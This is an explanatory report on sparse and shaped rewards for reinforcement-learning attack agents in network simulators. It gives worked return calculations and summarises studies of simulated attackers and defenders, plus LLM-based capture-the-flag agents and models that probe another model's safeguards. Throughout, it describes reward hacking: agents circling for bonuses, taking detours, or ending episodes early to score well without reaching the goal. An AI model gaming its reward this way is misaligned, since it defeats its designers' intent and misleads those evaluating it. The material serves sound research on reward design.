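# Shaped and sparse rewards for reinforcement-learning attack agents

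## What attack agents are rewarded for

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a number, called the reward, after each action and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. An attack agent is a program trained this way to reach an adversarial goal, such as copying data out of a simulated company network or beating an opponent in a game. Security researchers build attack agents mostly to find weaknesses before somebody else does, and to give automated defenders something to practise against.

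A designer can reward an attack agent only for reaching its goal. This reward is harder to get wrong, but an untrained agent may almost never reach the goal and then has nothing to learn from. Rewarding intermediate steps as well, such as finding a machine or obtaining a password, gives the agent feedback early on but may teach it to collect those rewards instead of reaching the goal. Some researchers take a middle position and allow only bonuses that cannot outweigh success. The right choice depends largely on how often agents succeed early in training, what they have done when rewarded for steps, and whether anyone would notice an agent collecting step rewards instead of reaching the goal.

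### One intrusion, scored twice

For example, *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers trained to steal data in a simulator called NetSecGame. The simulated network has one subnetwork of five client machines and another of five servers, with a firewall between them. The agent starts in control of a random client machine. It has to get into the server subnetwork, find the server that holds the target data, take control of it and copy the data to an outside machine (exfiltrate it). Its available actions are scanning a network, listing the services on a machine, exploiting a service, looking for data and exfiltrating data.

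Suppose an agent does this in nine actions, two of them wasted. The table shows how this invented episode scores under a reward for success only, and then under a reward that Ondřej and colleagues gave to one of their agents. The second reward takes the simulator's own reward (here −1 per action and +100 for success), adds 50 if the action changed the state of the game, subtracts 50 if it did not, and divides the result by ten.

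| Action | Success only | With bonuses and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan the server subnetwork | 0 | +4.9 |
| 2. Repeat the scan, learning nothing | 0 | −5.1 |
| 3. List the services on server A | 0 | +4.9 |
| 4. List the services on server B | 0 | +4.9 |
| 5. Take control of server A, which holds nothing of interest | 0 | +4.9 |
| 6. List the services on server A again | 0 | −5.1 |
| 7. Take control of server B | 0 | +4.9 |
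| 8. Find the data on server B | 0 | +4.9 |
| 9. Copy the data out | +100 | +14.9 |
| Total | +100 | +34.1 |

The two totals, 100 and 34.1, are on different scales and can't be meaningfully compared. It is more useful to see how each reward scores a worse episode. If the intrusion stops after the eighth action, one move short of the theft, the success-only score is 0, the same as for eight repetitions of a useless scan. The shaped reward gives the near miss 19.2 and the eight useless scans −40.8. It therefore distinguishes a promising attempt from a hopeless one, which is the main reason to reward intermediate steps. It also gives as much reward for the irrelevant server A as for server B.

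### States, policies and returns

The state is everything about the environment that affects what can happen next, including which machines exist, which of them the attacker controls and what the firewall blocks. Attack agents rarely see all of it. In NetSecGame, the agent sees only the networks, machines, services, data and firewall blocks it has discovered so far. Ondřej and colleagues estimate that even the small network in this scenario has roughly 7.8 × 10¹⁷ possible states. An action is one fully specified move, such as listing the services on one particular machine from another. The scenario has 1,034 such actions, though Ondřej and colleagues assume that only 10 to 100 are available at a typical moment.

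A policy is the rule the agent learns in training for choosing its next action, often by assigning a probability to each available action. An episode is one attempt, from a fresh start until it ends. In NetSecGame, an episode ends on success, on failure, or after 100 steps. *POMDP Formulation*, part of the documentation for another attack simulator, C-CyberBattleSim, lists similar endings: the agent reaches its goal, runs out of steps, or is stopped by a defender.

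The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the success-only episode above has a return of about 92 instead of 100, because the reward comes eight steps after the start. The same success on the hundredth step would give a return of about 37. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so the designer's intentions affect the result only as far as they are reflected in the reward.

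An agent receives a sparse reward only at rare events, usually when it reaches the goal. A shaped reward adds terms for intermediate steps, and researchers also call it dense when most steps carry a reward. An added term is a heuristic bonus if the designer chose it by hand for a tactic or sign of progress that should lead to success. One example is the +50 for a changed state, which is based on the guess that an action that changes something usually helps. A step penalty is a small fixed deduction for every action, meant to make shorter attacks score better. A terminal reward is a reward or penalty that the agent receives once, when the episode ends.

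People use "sparse" and "shaped" loosely. Ondřej and colleagues call their scenario's basic reward sparse, although it includes a penalty of −1 at every step. That seems fair, since the penalty is the same whatever the agent does and so gives no hint of where the goal is. The label is less clearly right for the reward's −10 penalty for a failed action, which does separate some actions from others. The distinction between sparse and shaped rewards matters because added terms can change which policy has the highest return. Potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus equal to the discounted change in a score assigned to states, avoids this under certain conditions.

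### The kinds of attack agent

Much of the evidence concerns agents in network simulators. The best-known simulator, CyberBattleSim, models how an intruder moves from machine to machine after the first break-in. According to Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), no exploit code runs in it. A vulnerability is an entry with a precondition, a probability of success and an outcome, such as a leaked password. In one toy network, the best attack takes about 20 actions, and human players need about 50 on their first try. Other simulators are more detailed. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) models an emulated network of 37 virtual machines as graphs of about 800 possible attack steps each, with the attacker choosing one step at a time. It also tests its agents only in simulation. Such results are easy to repeat, but they don't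 establish how well the agents would perform on real networks.

Language models can also serve as attack agents. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters that types commands on a sandboxed test machine and reads the output. Its tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must find a hidden string, the flag. A program can compare the string the agent submits with the flag. An automatic check of whether the agent reached its goal, like this one, is called a verifier.

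Adversaries in games train against an opponent, often a fixed one also trained by machine learning, and the rules of the game determine who won. The remaining kind of attack agent is a model that tests another model's safeguards by writing inputs meant to draw out a response that the target should refuse. Success is much harder to establish here because another model, the judge, usually scores the response and can be wrong. Even an agent rewarded only for success is then rewarded for any response the judge accepts as a success.

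Some of the most direct comparisons of sparse and shaped rewards concern agents that defend simulated networks. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) varied the reward while training defenders in two simulators, on networks of several sizes and with different learning algorithms. Attackers and defenders learn by the same algorithms, often in the same simulator, and designers of both are tempted to add a reward term for everything that looks good or bad. Sometimes the two rewards are even the same numbers with the sign reversed, as in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023), which extended Microsoft's simulator with a defender whose reward at each step is the negative of the attacker's last reward.

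The tasks still differ in ways that limit what defender results can show about attackers. An attacker typically has to reach a rare event, while a defender has to prevent one and can score well by luck. Kunz and colleagues point out that their defender gets a high reward it hasn't earned whenever the attacker is weak. Defender results are therefore decent evidence of how a reward's structure affects learning and the resulting behaviour, but poor evidence of how often an attacker will succeed by chance.

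### Reward functions in use

The table below lists reward functions that researchers have used. NetSecGame appears three times because Ondřej and colleagues trained different agents in one scenario with different rewards. Their conceptual agent replaces addresses with descriptions of each machine's role. The node values for CyberBattleSim come from *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025), a study of how attackers in that simulator learn. A domain controller is the server that manages accounts and logins for a whole network.

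| Source | Agent | For success | Along the way | For other endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ondřej and colleagues | Simulated attacker, basic reward of the exfiltration scenario | +100 | −1 per step; −10 for a failed action; −5 for a false positive | None listed |
| Ondřej and colleagues | Simulated attacker, conceptual agent in the same scenario | +1000 | −100 if the state is unchanged, otherwise −1 | −1000 for detection or failure; −100 for a timeout |
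| Ondřej and colleagues | Simulated attacker, agent with the state-change bonus in the same scenario | Basic reward | Basic reward, +50 for a changed state or −50 for an unchanged one; everything divided by 10 | Basic reward |
| Goel and colleagues | Simulated attacker in CyberBattleSim | No separate payment | Value of each machine taken, e.g. 100 for a domain controller, 10 for a workstation | None listed |
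| Nyberg and colleagues | Simulated attacker in the MAL Simulator | Value of each goal step, set by the priority of the data | −1 for any other step | None listed |
| Kong and colleagues | Language-model attacker on capture-the-flag tasks | +1.0 for the flag | +0.1 for a valid command that runs; −0.1 for a malformed or failed one | −0.2 for a failed flag submission |
| Kunz and colleagues | Simulated defender in CyberBattleSim | None | The attacker's last reward, negated; a penalty for invalid actions | −5000 if too little of the network stays available |

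Multiplying a whole reward function by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the meaningful differences between rows are in the ratios of their rewards, not in absolute values such as +1000 and +1.0. In the basic NetSecGame reward, the reward for success is 100 times the size of the step penalty. In Pentest-R1, the flag earns as much as ten valid commands. With the state-change bonus, the +100 for a completed theft is equal to the reward for only two changes of state.

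Large penalties can outweigh the reward for success, just as bonuses can. The conceptual agent receives no positive reward before the end of an episode, but its penalties still signal progress, because an action that changes something receives −1 and an action that changes nothing receives −100. An episode of 99 wasted steps and a timeout totals −10,000, ten times the size of the success reward. The defender's penalty of −5000 for breaking the availability rule is also disproportionately large. According to Kunz and colleagues, trained attackers in CyberBattleSim collect roughly 270 to 430 in an episode of 1,500 steps, so breaking the rule once reduces the defender's reward by more than ten such intrusions would.

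CyberBattleSim doesn't fit neatly into either category. Microsoft describes the attacker's goal as maximising cumulative reward by discovering and taking over machines, so the rewards along the way also define success. Goel and colleagues write the total reward as the sum of the values of all compromised machines. This looks like a simplification, because repeating an action could not raise that sum, yet they mention agents that inflate their reward by repeating low-value connections without advancing the attack. Kunz and colleagues say that the reward also depends on the type of action and its result, and that the attacker loses reward for attempting impossible actions.

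The reward in C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function* is one of the more elaborate, and each part of it reflects the designer's guess about what a good attack looks like. It combines weighted terms for owning, discovering and disabling machines with fixed bonuses for escalating privileges, evading defences, collecting data, exfiltrating it and winning the episode. It also includes many penalties, such as one for attacking a machine that the agent already owns.

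### How training uses the reward

In policy-gradient training, the agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm then makes each action it took more or less probable according to how things turned out. The basic update follows the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $A_t$, the advantage, measures how much better the rewards from that step on were than expected. The expectation usually comes from a second network that learns to predict returns. If the advantage is positive the action becomes more likely next time, and if it is negative, less likely. Nyberg and colleagues trained their attacker with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a version that limits how far one round of updates can move the probabilities. By the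 time the reward reaches the update it is a single number per step. The algorithm cannot tell a +50 for progress from a +50 for half a success.

Many simulated attackers, including two of the NetSecGame agents in the table, use a value-based method instead. They estimate the return from each action in each state and mostly pick the action with the highest estimate. After each action, its estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The effect of a distant reward therefore spreads backwards through the estimates one step at a time, and a bonus halfway gives earlier actions a closer reward to learn from.

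Group-relative training doesn't use a network to predict returns. Kong and colleagues had their model make four attempts at the same task and compared each attempt's total reward with the average of the four. In an invented example using their reward, the first attempt captures the flag after four valid commands and scores 1.4. The second runs eight valid commands, finds nothing and scores 0.8. The third has five valid commands and three failures, for 0.2, and the fourth submits a wrong flag after two valid commands, for 0. The average is 0.6, so training reinforces the first attempt (+0.8) and, more weakly, the second (+0.2), even though the second never found the flag. It discourages the other two. With a reward for the flag alone, the totals would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and training would reinforce only the successful attempt. If all four attempts failed under that reward, every total would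 equal the average and the model would learn nothing from them. Kong and colleagues apply each attempt's result equally to all the text the model wrote during it, so training reinforces a clumsy command in a successful attempt as much as the command that found the flag.

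## How a bonus or penalty can make the wrong behaviour score best

For a small enough task, you can work out by hand which policy has the highest return. Suppose an attack agent moves between the machines (hosts) of a simulated network. Its shortest route to the goal takes four steps: three moves between hosts, then a final action that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.95. The designer wants the agent to spread through the network, so they add a bonus b for every move between hosts, including moves back to hosts it has already visited.

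### Circling between hosts

An agent that goes straight to the goal collects three bonuses and then the reward for success:

$$G_{\text{goal}} = b(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2) + 10\gamma^3 \approx 2.85b + 8.57$$

An agent that moves back and forth between two hosts forever never succeeds, but its bonuses never stop either:

$$G_{\text{circle}} = b(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} = 20b$$

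| Bonus per move | Return for going to the goal | Return for circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.57 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 9.43 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11.43 | 20 |

With b = 1, the bonus is only a tenth of the reward for success, but circling returns nearly twice as much as succeeding.

To find where the ranking switches, note that both agents collect the same bonuses on the first three steps, so those cancel. What remains is 10γ³ for the agent that succeeds and γ³b/(1−γ) for the one that keeps moving. The factor γ³ cancels too, which leaves

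$$b = 10(1-\gamma) = 0.5$$

If the goal were forty steps away and every move before the last earned b, both sides of the comparison would be multiplied by γ³⁹ and the threshold would still be 0.5. For an agent one step from the goal, delaying success by one step reduces the 10 by 5%, a loss of 0.5, and earns b. If b is larger than 0.5, delaying scores better than finishing. The same is true at every later step, because the agent's situation hasn't changed.

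The threshold falls as γ approaches 1. It is 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999, and without discounting any positive bonus is too large unless something else ends the episode. This is a problem because designers choose a γ close to 1 when the goal is far away, which is also when they most want to add bonuses. For example, if an attempt can last fifteen commands under the undiscounted reward of Kong and colleagues, fifteen valid commands that find nothing would score 1.5, while capturing a flag after four valid commands would score 1.4.

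Several features of real training tasks make circling less attractive. If only every second move in the loop earns the bonus, the threshold in the example rises to 10(1−γ²), or 0.975. A defender with a 5% chance of ending the episode after each step has the same effect, because the agent then discounts future bonuses for risk as well as delay. A limit of 100 steps barely matters at γ = 0.95, where circling up to the limit still returns 19.88b. None of these features removes the problem, and a designer who relies on them has to redo the calculation for each environment.

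Rewarding the level of progress, instead of moves, has a similar flaw. Suppose an agent receives a score between 0 and 1 at every step for how far it has got. An attempt that climbs evenly to 1 over 20 steps collects 10.5 in total, while one that jumps to 0.8 on the first step and stays there for all 20 steps collects 16 without finishing. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training visual agents for long tasks, includes a general version of this calculation, in which a failed attempt outscores a successful one once the episode is long enough.

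### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case of circling. The agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a bonus whenever it headed for the goal, with no penalty when it turned back. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the stretch towards the goal and losing none on the stretch back.

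Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account and reduce the problem to four positions in a row with the goal at the end. Each ordinary step scores −1, reaching the goal scores 100, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. Riding straight to the goal scores 106 in total. But a step forward and a step back together add 1, so without discounting or a time limit, a longer ride can always score more.

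In a controlled version of the experiment, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*) placed an agent in one corner of a 20 × 20 grid, with the goal in the opposite corner. One group of agents received a reward only at the goal. Another also received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, toward the goal. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agents with the bonus got worse as training went on, because they learned to collect it in a loop instead of heading for the goal. With the discount factor γ of 0.99 used there, stepping right and then left forever has a discounted return of about 50, so the reward for reaching the goal would have to be roughly 50 times the bonus to compete.

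A designer can introduce such a bonus without meaning to. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race, even though it kept catching fire and crashing into other boats. In terms of the worked example, b was positive and the reward for success was zero, so no choice of γ would have helped.

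These agents rode bicycles, crossed grids and raced boats, but the same arithmetic applies to attack agents because it depends only on the rewards and on which moves the agent can repeat. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that are not differences in a score assigned to states. The report later covers the case for restricting bonuses to that form, as well as what attack agents themselves have done.

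### Detours for bonuses that can't repeat

An obvious repair is to pay the bonus only once per host. Circling then earns nothing after the first visits, but the agent can still gain by visiting hosts that have nothing to do with the goal. Let V be the value of continuing to the goal, meaning the discounted sum of everything the agent would receive from now on if it went there directly. A detour that takes one step and earns one bonus returns b + γV instead of V. It therefore pays whenever

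$$b > (1-\gamma)V$$

Just before the final action of the worked example, V is 10 and the threshold is 0.5 again. With b = 1 and ten extra hosts within reach, an agent that visits all of them on the way to the goal earns a return of 14.87, compared with 11.43 for going straight there, but it succeeds on the fourteenth step instead of the fourth. This failure is milder than circling because the agent runs out of new hosts and then reaches the goal, unless a defender or the step limit stops it first.

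When the rest of the route earns no bonuses, the bonus needed to cause a detour depends on the distance to success. If success comes 20 steps after the next step, V is only 3.58, and a bonus of 0.18 is enough to make the agent take a detour. A longer detour needs a larger bonus. Going out to a host and back takes two steps, so the condition becomes b > (1−γ²)V.

By this measure, the state-change bonus that Ondřej and colleagues gave one of their NetSecGame agents is very large. If γ is 0.99, delaying the final theft by a step reduces its discounted value by about 0.15, while an action that changes the state earns 4.9. In theory, the best policy under that reward is to make every discovery and take over every machine that the step limit allows before copying out the data. That might suit a designer who wants a map of all the weaknesses in a network, but it isn't what a reward for stealing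 data quickly and quietly should produce.

Detours may be acceptable if the agent learns faster. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) analyses tasks in which the agent can visit each subgoal only once per episode. Where several routes lead to the goal, rewarding the subgoals greatly reduced the computation needed to reach it, but the agent might not find the shortest path. With a reward only at the goal, the agent found the shortest path but needed much more computation. The paper's experiments in small grid mazes agreed with the analysis.

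### Penalties that make early failure attractive

A designer who sees an agent circling may penalise it for every step. This works in the example. With b = 1 and a penalty of −1 per step, each move between hosts nets zero, so circling returns 0, while going to the goal returns 7.72. The drawback is that an agent can also avoid step penalties by ending the episode early.

In a longer task without discounting, each step earns a reward of −1, success takes 20 steps and earns +10, and detection earns −5 and ends the episode. An agent that succeeds scores 10 − 20 = −10, while one that a defender catches on the first step scores −1 − 5 = −6, so the highest-scoring policy is to get caught immediately. A discount factor of 0.95 raises the successful agent's score to −9.06, which is still below −6.

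In general, with a step penalty c, a reward R for success after n steps and a penalty D for detection, immediate capture scores better when

$$c(n-1) > R + D$$

With the numbers above, this happens on any route longer than 16 steps. A reward that works well on a small network can therefore fail on a larger one. Halving the step penalty would solve the problem here, because success would then score 0 and immediate capture −5.5. Any detection penalty above 9 would also solve it.

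A large enough detection penalty can also make doing nothing score best. Suppose there is no step penalty, success adds 10 points, detection subtracts 20, and even the best attack succeeds only 60% of the time and is detected otherwise. Attacking then has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, while doing nothing scores 0. Doing nothing is the right behaviour if the designer considers a detection twice as bad as a success is good, but if the −20 was just a round number meant to encourage stealth, the trained agent will look broken.

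*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies planning tasks where the agent sees only part of the state. It reports a similar sensitivity to the size of the reward for reaching the goal. The agent might do nothing if this reward was too small, or ignore other important parts of the task if it was too large. For the hardest setting, three numbers were tuned together: a multiplier on the environment's own rewards, the goal reward, and a penalty for running out of time.

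### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number to every reward can often change how policies rank, unlike multiplying every reward by the same positive number. In an undiscounted episode of T steps, adding c to every reward adds cT to the return. If all episodes have the same length, every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. If the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends, policies with longer episodes gain more from a positive c and lose more from a negative one.

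Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The best policy is to take the shortest path. If every reward is increased by 2, each step gives a reward of 1 and the best policy is to avoid the goal. The same thing happens in the four-step example with no bonus for moves, where adding 1 to every reward raises the return for success from 8.57 to 12.28 and the return for wandering forever from 0 to 20.

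Adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour scores best, because the steps after an episode ends count as 0 and don't receive the constant. A longer episode then raises the total reward if typical rewards are above zero and lowers it if they are below. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. The agent avoids actions that lead to certain termination if rewards are never negative, but if they are always negative, it takes an action that ends the episode immediately whenever one is available. Rescaling rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 is enough to switch the agent from the first behaviour to the second.

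Experiments with imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert, show the effect in trained agents. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared learned rewards that were always positive, always negative, or neutral. In every environment, agents with positive rewards failed to learn the task, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well in grid worlds where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could also end in other ways, agents with negative rewards ended them sooner than agents with neutral rewards but succeeded less often.

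Attack episodes are of the latter sort. The good results in the simpler worlds are also a reason to evaluate algorithms carefully. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that differ only in whether every reward is +1 or −1, because an algorithm biased towards ending episodes early looks very good on one and very bad on the other.

One remedy is to run every episode for the same number of steps. For rewards learned from human judgements, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes representing the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is always 0. This gives the rewards a fixed zero point, so the learning method can't choose the constant arbitrarily. Shifting the rewards later can still do harm.

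### When the reward is right and training still goes wrong

An agent may circle between hosts even when the bonus is small enough that reaching the goal scores best, so circling doesn't prove that the bonus is too large. Suppose b is 0.3. Going to the goal returns 9.43 and circling returns only 6, but an agent that has never reached the goal can't compare the two. It has seen that moving between hosts earns reward and that other actions don't, so training makes those moves more likely. The agent may then settle into circling without ever trying the action that earns 10.

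Penalties can also favour the wrong behaviour. If the penalty for detection in the 20-step task is raised from 5 to 20, success (−10) now scores better than immediate capture (−21). But an untrained agent that wanders for 100 steps without finding the goal gets −100, so it would score much better by getting caught at once. The conceptual agent of Ondřej and colleagues has a reward with this property. A competent attack scores far better than a detection, but the penalties for eleven actions that change nothing add up to more than the penalty of 1000 for being detected. An agent that wastes most of its moves would therefore score better if a defender were present and detected it early.

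The two failures need different fixes. If the bonus has changed the best policy, the designer has to change the reward, because more training makes the agent worse, as it did for the grid agents of Harutyunyan and colleagues. If the best policy is unchanged, more exploration may be enough. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds a standard term to training that favours varied actions, because with a sparse reward the agent would otherwise settle on a poor policy that small changes don't improve. A designer who knows one successful sequence of actions can often identify the failure by comparing that sequence's score under the training reward with the trained agent's score. If the agent scores higher, the fault is in the reward, and if it scores lower, training has failed to find a better policy.

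An agent can learn a suboptimal policy even when a bonus is designed to leave the best policy unchanged. *RECREG* (2026), which presents a method for keeping agents within safety rules while they learn, tested one such bonus, potential-based shaping, in a grid world. The bonus slightly destabilised learning, which converged on a suboptimal policy. With a different bonus, which encouraged short cycles back to a safe starting condition, learning converged on an optimal policy. If the environment met the conditions under which potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, the failure came from training rather than the reward. However, this was one small ablation, so it provides little evidence of how common such failures are.

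Changing the optimum doesn't always ruin the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a bonus for pushing the cart towards the side where the pole leans. Holding the pole perfectly upright is optimal in the original task but never earns the bonus, so the bonus favours keeping the pole wobbling. These agents still did much better than the agents on the grid, because the task was to keep the episode going, and repeatedly collecting the bonus is one way to do that. Agents that defend a network have a similar task, so a bonus that did a defender no harm may still harm an attacker.

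## The case for rewarding only success

Some researchers conclude from such failures that a designer should reward the outcome and let the agent learn its tactics in training. Bates and colleagues, whose agents defend networks instead of attacking them, make the most detailed argument for this. They recommend sparse rewards tied to the goal as the default but don't claim that these work better for every task.

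One objection to hand-designed rewards is that they assign a value to each tactic, often without any basis. In the default reward of CAGE 2, a popular simulator for training defenders, the defender loses 1 point for restoring a machine to its original configuration. For each step that an attacker controls a machine, the defender loses 1 point if it is an enterprise server and 0.1 if it is an employee's computer. The penalty for restoring an employee's computer is therefore the same as for leaving it compromised for ten steps. Yawning Titan, another simulator, deducts 10 points for isolating a machine, 8 for adding a fake one and 1 for restoring one. Bates and colleagues call these values arbitrary and found no clear justification for them. They admit that they also had to pick an arbitrary penalty when they wrote a simplified version that included decoys.

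Bonuses and penalties can also narrow the range of strategies an agent finds. They favour tactics the designer has thought of, so an unforeseen strategy has to achieve enough extra success to make up for the bonuses it misses. If the designer rewards only success, all routes to the goal earn the same reward, apart from discounting.

A designer may never notice either problem. According to Bates and colleagues, standard simulators evaluate defenders with the same reward used to train them. If that reward is too high for a tactic, an agent that overuses the tactic scores well in both training and evaluation.

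### Five rewards for defending agents

To test this, Bates and colleagues trained defenders under five rewards and compared them on a score that doesn't depend on the reward. Most of their experiments use Yawning Titan, which represents a network as a graph whose nodes are machines. They arranged 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes in a line, with a fixed entry point for the attacker. At each step, the attacker takes over another node with 90% probability and otherwise does nothing. The defender can scan the network or restore a node, and in an extended version it can also place a decoy.

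The other simulator, MiniCAGE, is a faster version of CAGE 2 with some bugs fixed. Its 13 machines are spread over three subnets: one for employees' computers, one for enterprise servers, and one that contains the attacker's target, the operational server. The defender has 145 possible actions, and the attacker knows enough about the network to take the shortest path.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
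|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no node is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | Not used |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised node; −0.5 for restoring, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | The default CAGE 2 reward |

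"Sparse positive" is a slightly misleading name because a good defender can earn this reward at every step, even though few of the network's possible states give it.

For each setting, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents from scratch and evaluated each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. In Yawning Titan they also varied whether the attacker or the defender moved first. Their ground-truth score for each step is the larger of two counts of compromised nodes, one taken midway through the step and one at the end, so a node still counts if the defender restores it immediately after the attacker takes it. The table shows the results for agents trained with PPO in the extended version of Yawning Titan, where lower scores are better.

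| Reward | Average over all sizes and move orders | Average with 50 nodes, attacker first | Optimal agents with 50 nodes, attacker first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 0.90 | 25 of 25 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 0.90 | 25 of 25 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 10.05 | 0 of 25 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 12.53 | 0 of 25 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 22.84 | 0 of 25 |

When the attacker moves first, even a perfect defender scores 0.90, because the attacker takes a node in 90% of steps before the defender can respond. When the defender moved first on the 50-node network, the optimum was 0. Of the 25 agents trained with each reward, 23 reached the optimum with the sparse positive reward and 24 with the sparse positive-negative reward, but again none did with a dense reward. The gap between sparse and dense rewards was much smaller on small networks. With 2 nodes,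 agents trained with the two best sparse rewards scored 0.60 and 0.92, and those trained with dense rewards scored 0.85 and 0.98. With 20 nodes, sparse positive-negative agents still scored 0.69, while agents trained with either dense reward scored above 8.

The sparse rewards didn't always do best. Without decoys, six of the 50 dense agents found the optimal policy on the 50-node network when the attacker moved first. When the defender moved first on that network, the sparse positive agents averaged 12.68 compromised nodes, worse than with either dense reward (8.30 and 8.77). Bates and colleagues also trained agents with a deep Q-network (DQN), a value-based method. The two best sparse rewards again had the lowest overall averages, at 1.12 and 1.48, compared with 3.80 and 5.44 for the dense ones. But when the defender moved first, the dense negative reward did best, at 0.77.

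A random order of moves, which Bates and colleagues consider the most realistic setting, was hard for agents trained with any of the rewards. With 50 nodes and decoys, the sparse positive agents averaged 26.98 compromised nodes and the dense agents 31 to 32. However, the best sparse positive agent scored 0.94, while the best dense agent scored 27.34. A designer who can train many agents and keep the best one would still prefer the sparse positive reward.

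Two entries in the published tables can't be right. One is an average of 8.73 compromised nodes for the complex dense reward on a five-node network, where the overall average implies about 1.65. The other is 14.31 for sparse positive-negative agents without decoys on the 50-node network with the defender moving first, where the other tables imply 1.43. Both look like misprints, and the overall averages quoted above don't seem to depend on them.

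### A closer contest in MiniCAGE

The results in MiniCAGE are more mixed. The table again covers agents trained with PPO. An impact is a disruption of the operational server, and privileged access means the attacker has administrator rights on a machine.

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Default reward | Sparse negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compromised machines | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 2.77 |
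| Same, in the worst 5% of cases | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 | 3.64 |
| Impacts per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 | 4.93 |
| Privileged access to enterprise servers, per episode | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 | 2.25 |
| Privileged access to employees' computers, per episode | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 | 1.07 |
| Mean score per step under the default reward | −1.37 | −1.01 | −0.99 | −2.25 |

The sparse positive agents had slightly fewer compromised machines on average than the default-reward agents, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (1.24 to 1.34 against 1.31 to 1.51). Their worst cases were worse, and they allowed about nine times as many impacts. The sparse positive-negative agents, which were explicitly penalized for impacts, allowed even more.

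The agents also defended different parts of the network. In an average episode, the sparse positive agents restored employees' computers 63 times and enterprise servers 3 times, while agents with the default reward restored employees' computers 16 times and enterprise servers 57 times. This fits the objection about arbitrary penalties, because the default reward penalizes restoring an employee's computer more than leaving it compromised. As a result, the attacker controlled enterprise servers, which are one step closer to its target, for much longer when it faced the default-reward agents.

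Which agent is better depends on what the operator wants to protect. The ground-truth score counts an employee's computer and the operational server equally, which is also a judgment about how much each matters. Bates and colleagues suggest that the extra impacts might disappear with more tuning, or that the best way to protect the operational server may be to sacrifice enterprise servers and keep the attacker stuck there. They think this would be untenable in a real network, but an operator who cares mainly about the operational server might accept the loss of enterprise servers.

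Two of the broader claims for sparse rewards also need qualifying. The first, from Bates and colleagues, is that sparsely rewarded agents use costly actions sparingly. In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive agents restored machines less often, 66 times per episode against 86. But in Yawning Titan, with decoys available and the attacker moving first, they restored a node on all 100 steps, against 88 and 81 for the dense agents, and nothing in their reward discouraged it. The second claim is that sparse rewards make training more reproducible. Learning curves were much steadier over time in Yawning Titan, but the normalised spread between separate training runs was the same for the sparse positive and dense negative rewards (0.12). In MiniCAGE, the spread was larger for the sparse positive reward than for the default reward (0.46 against 0.31).

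### Sparsity, sign and scale

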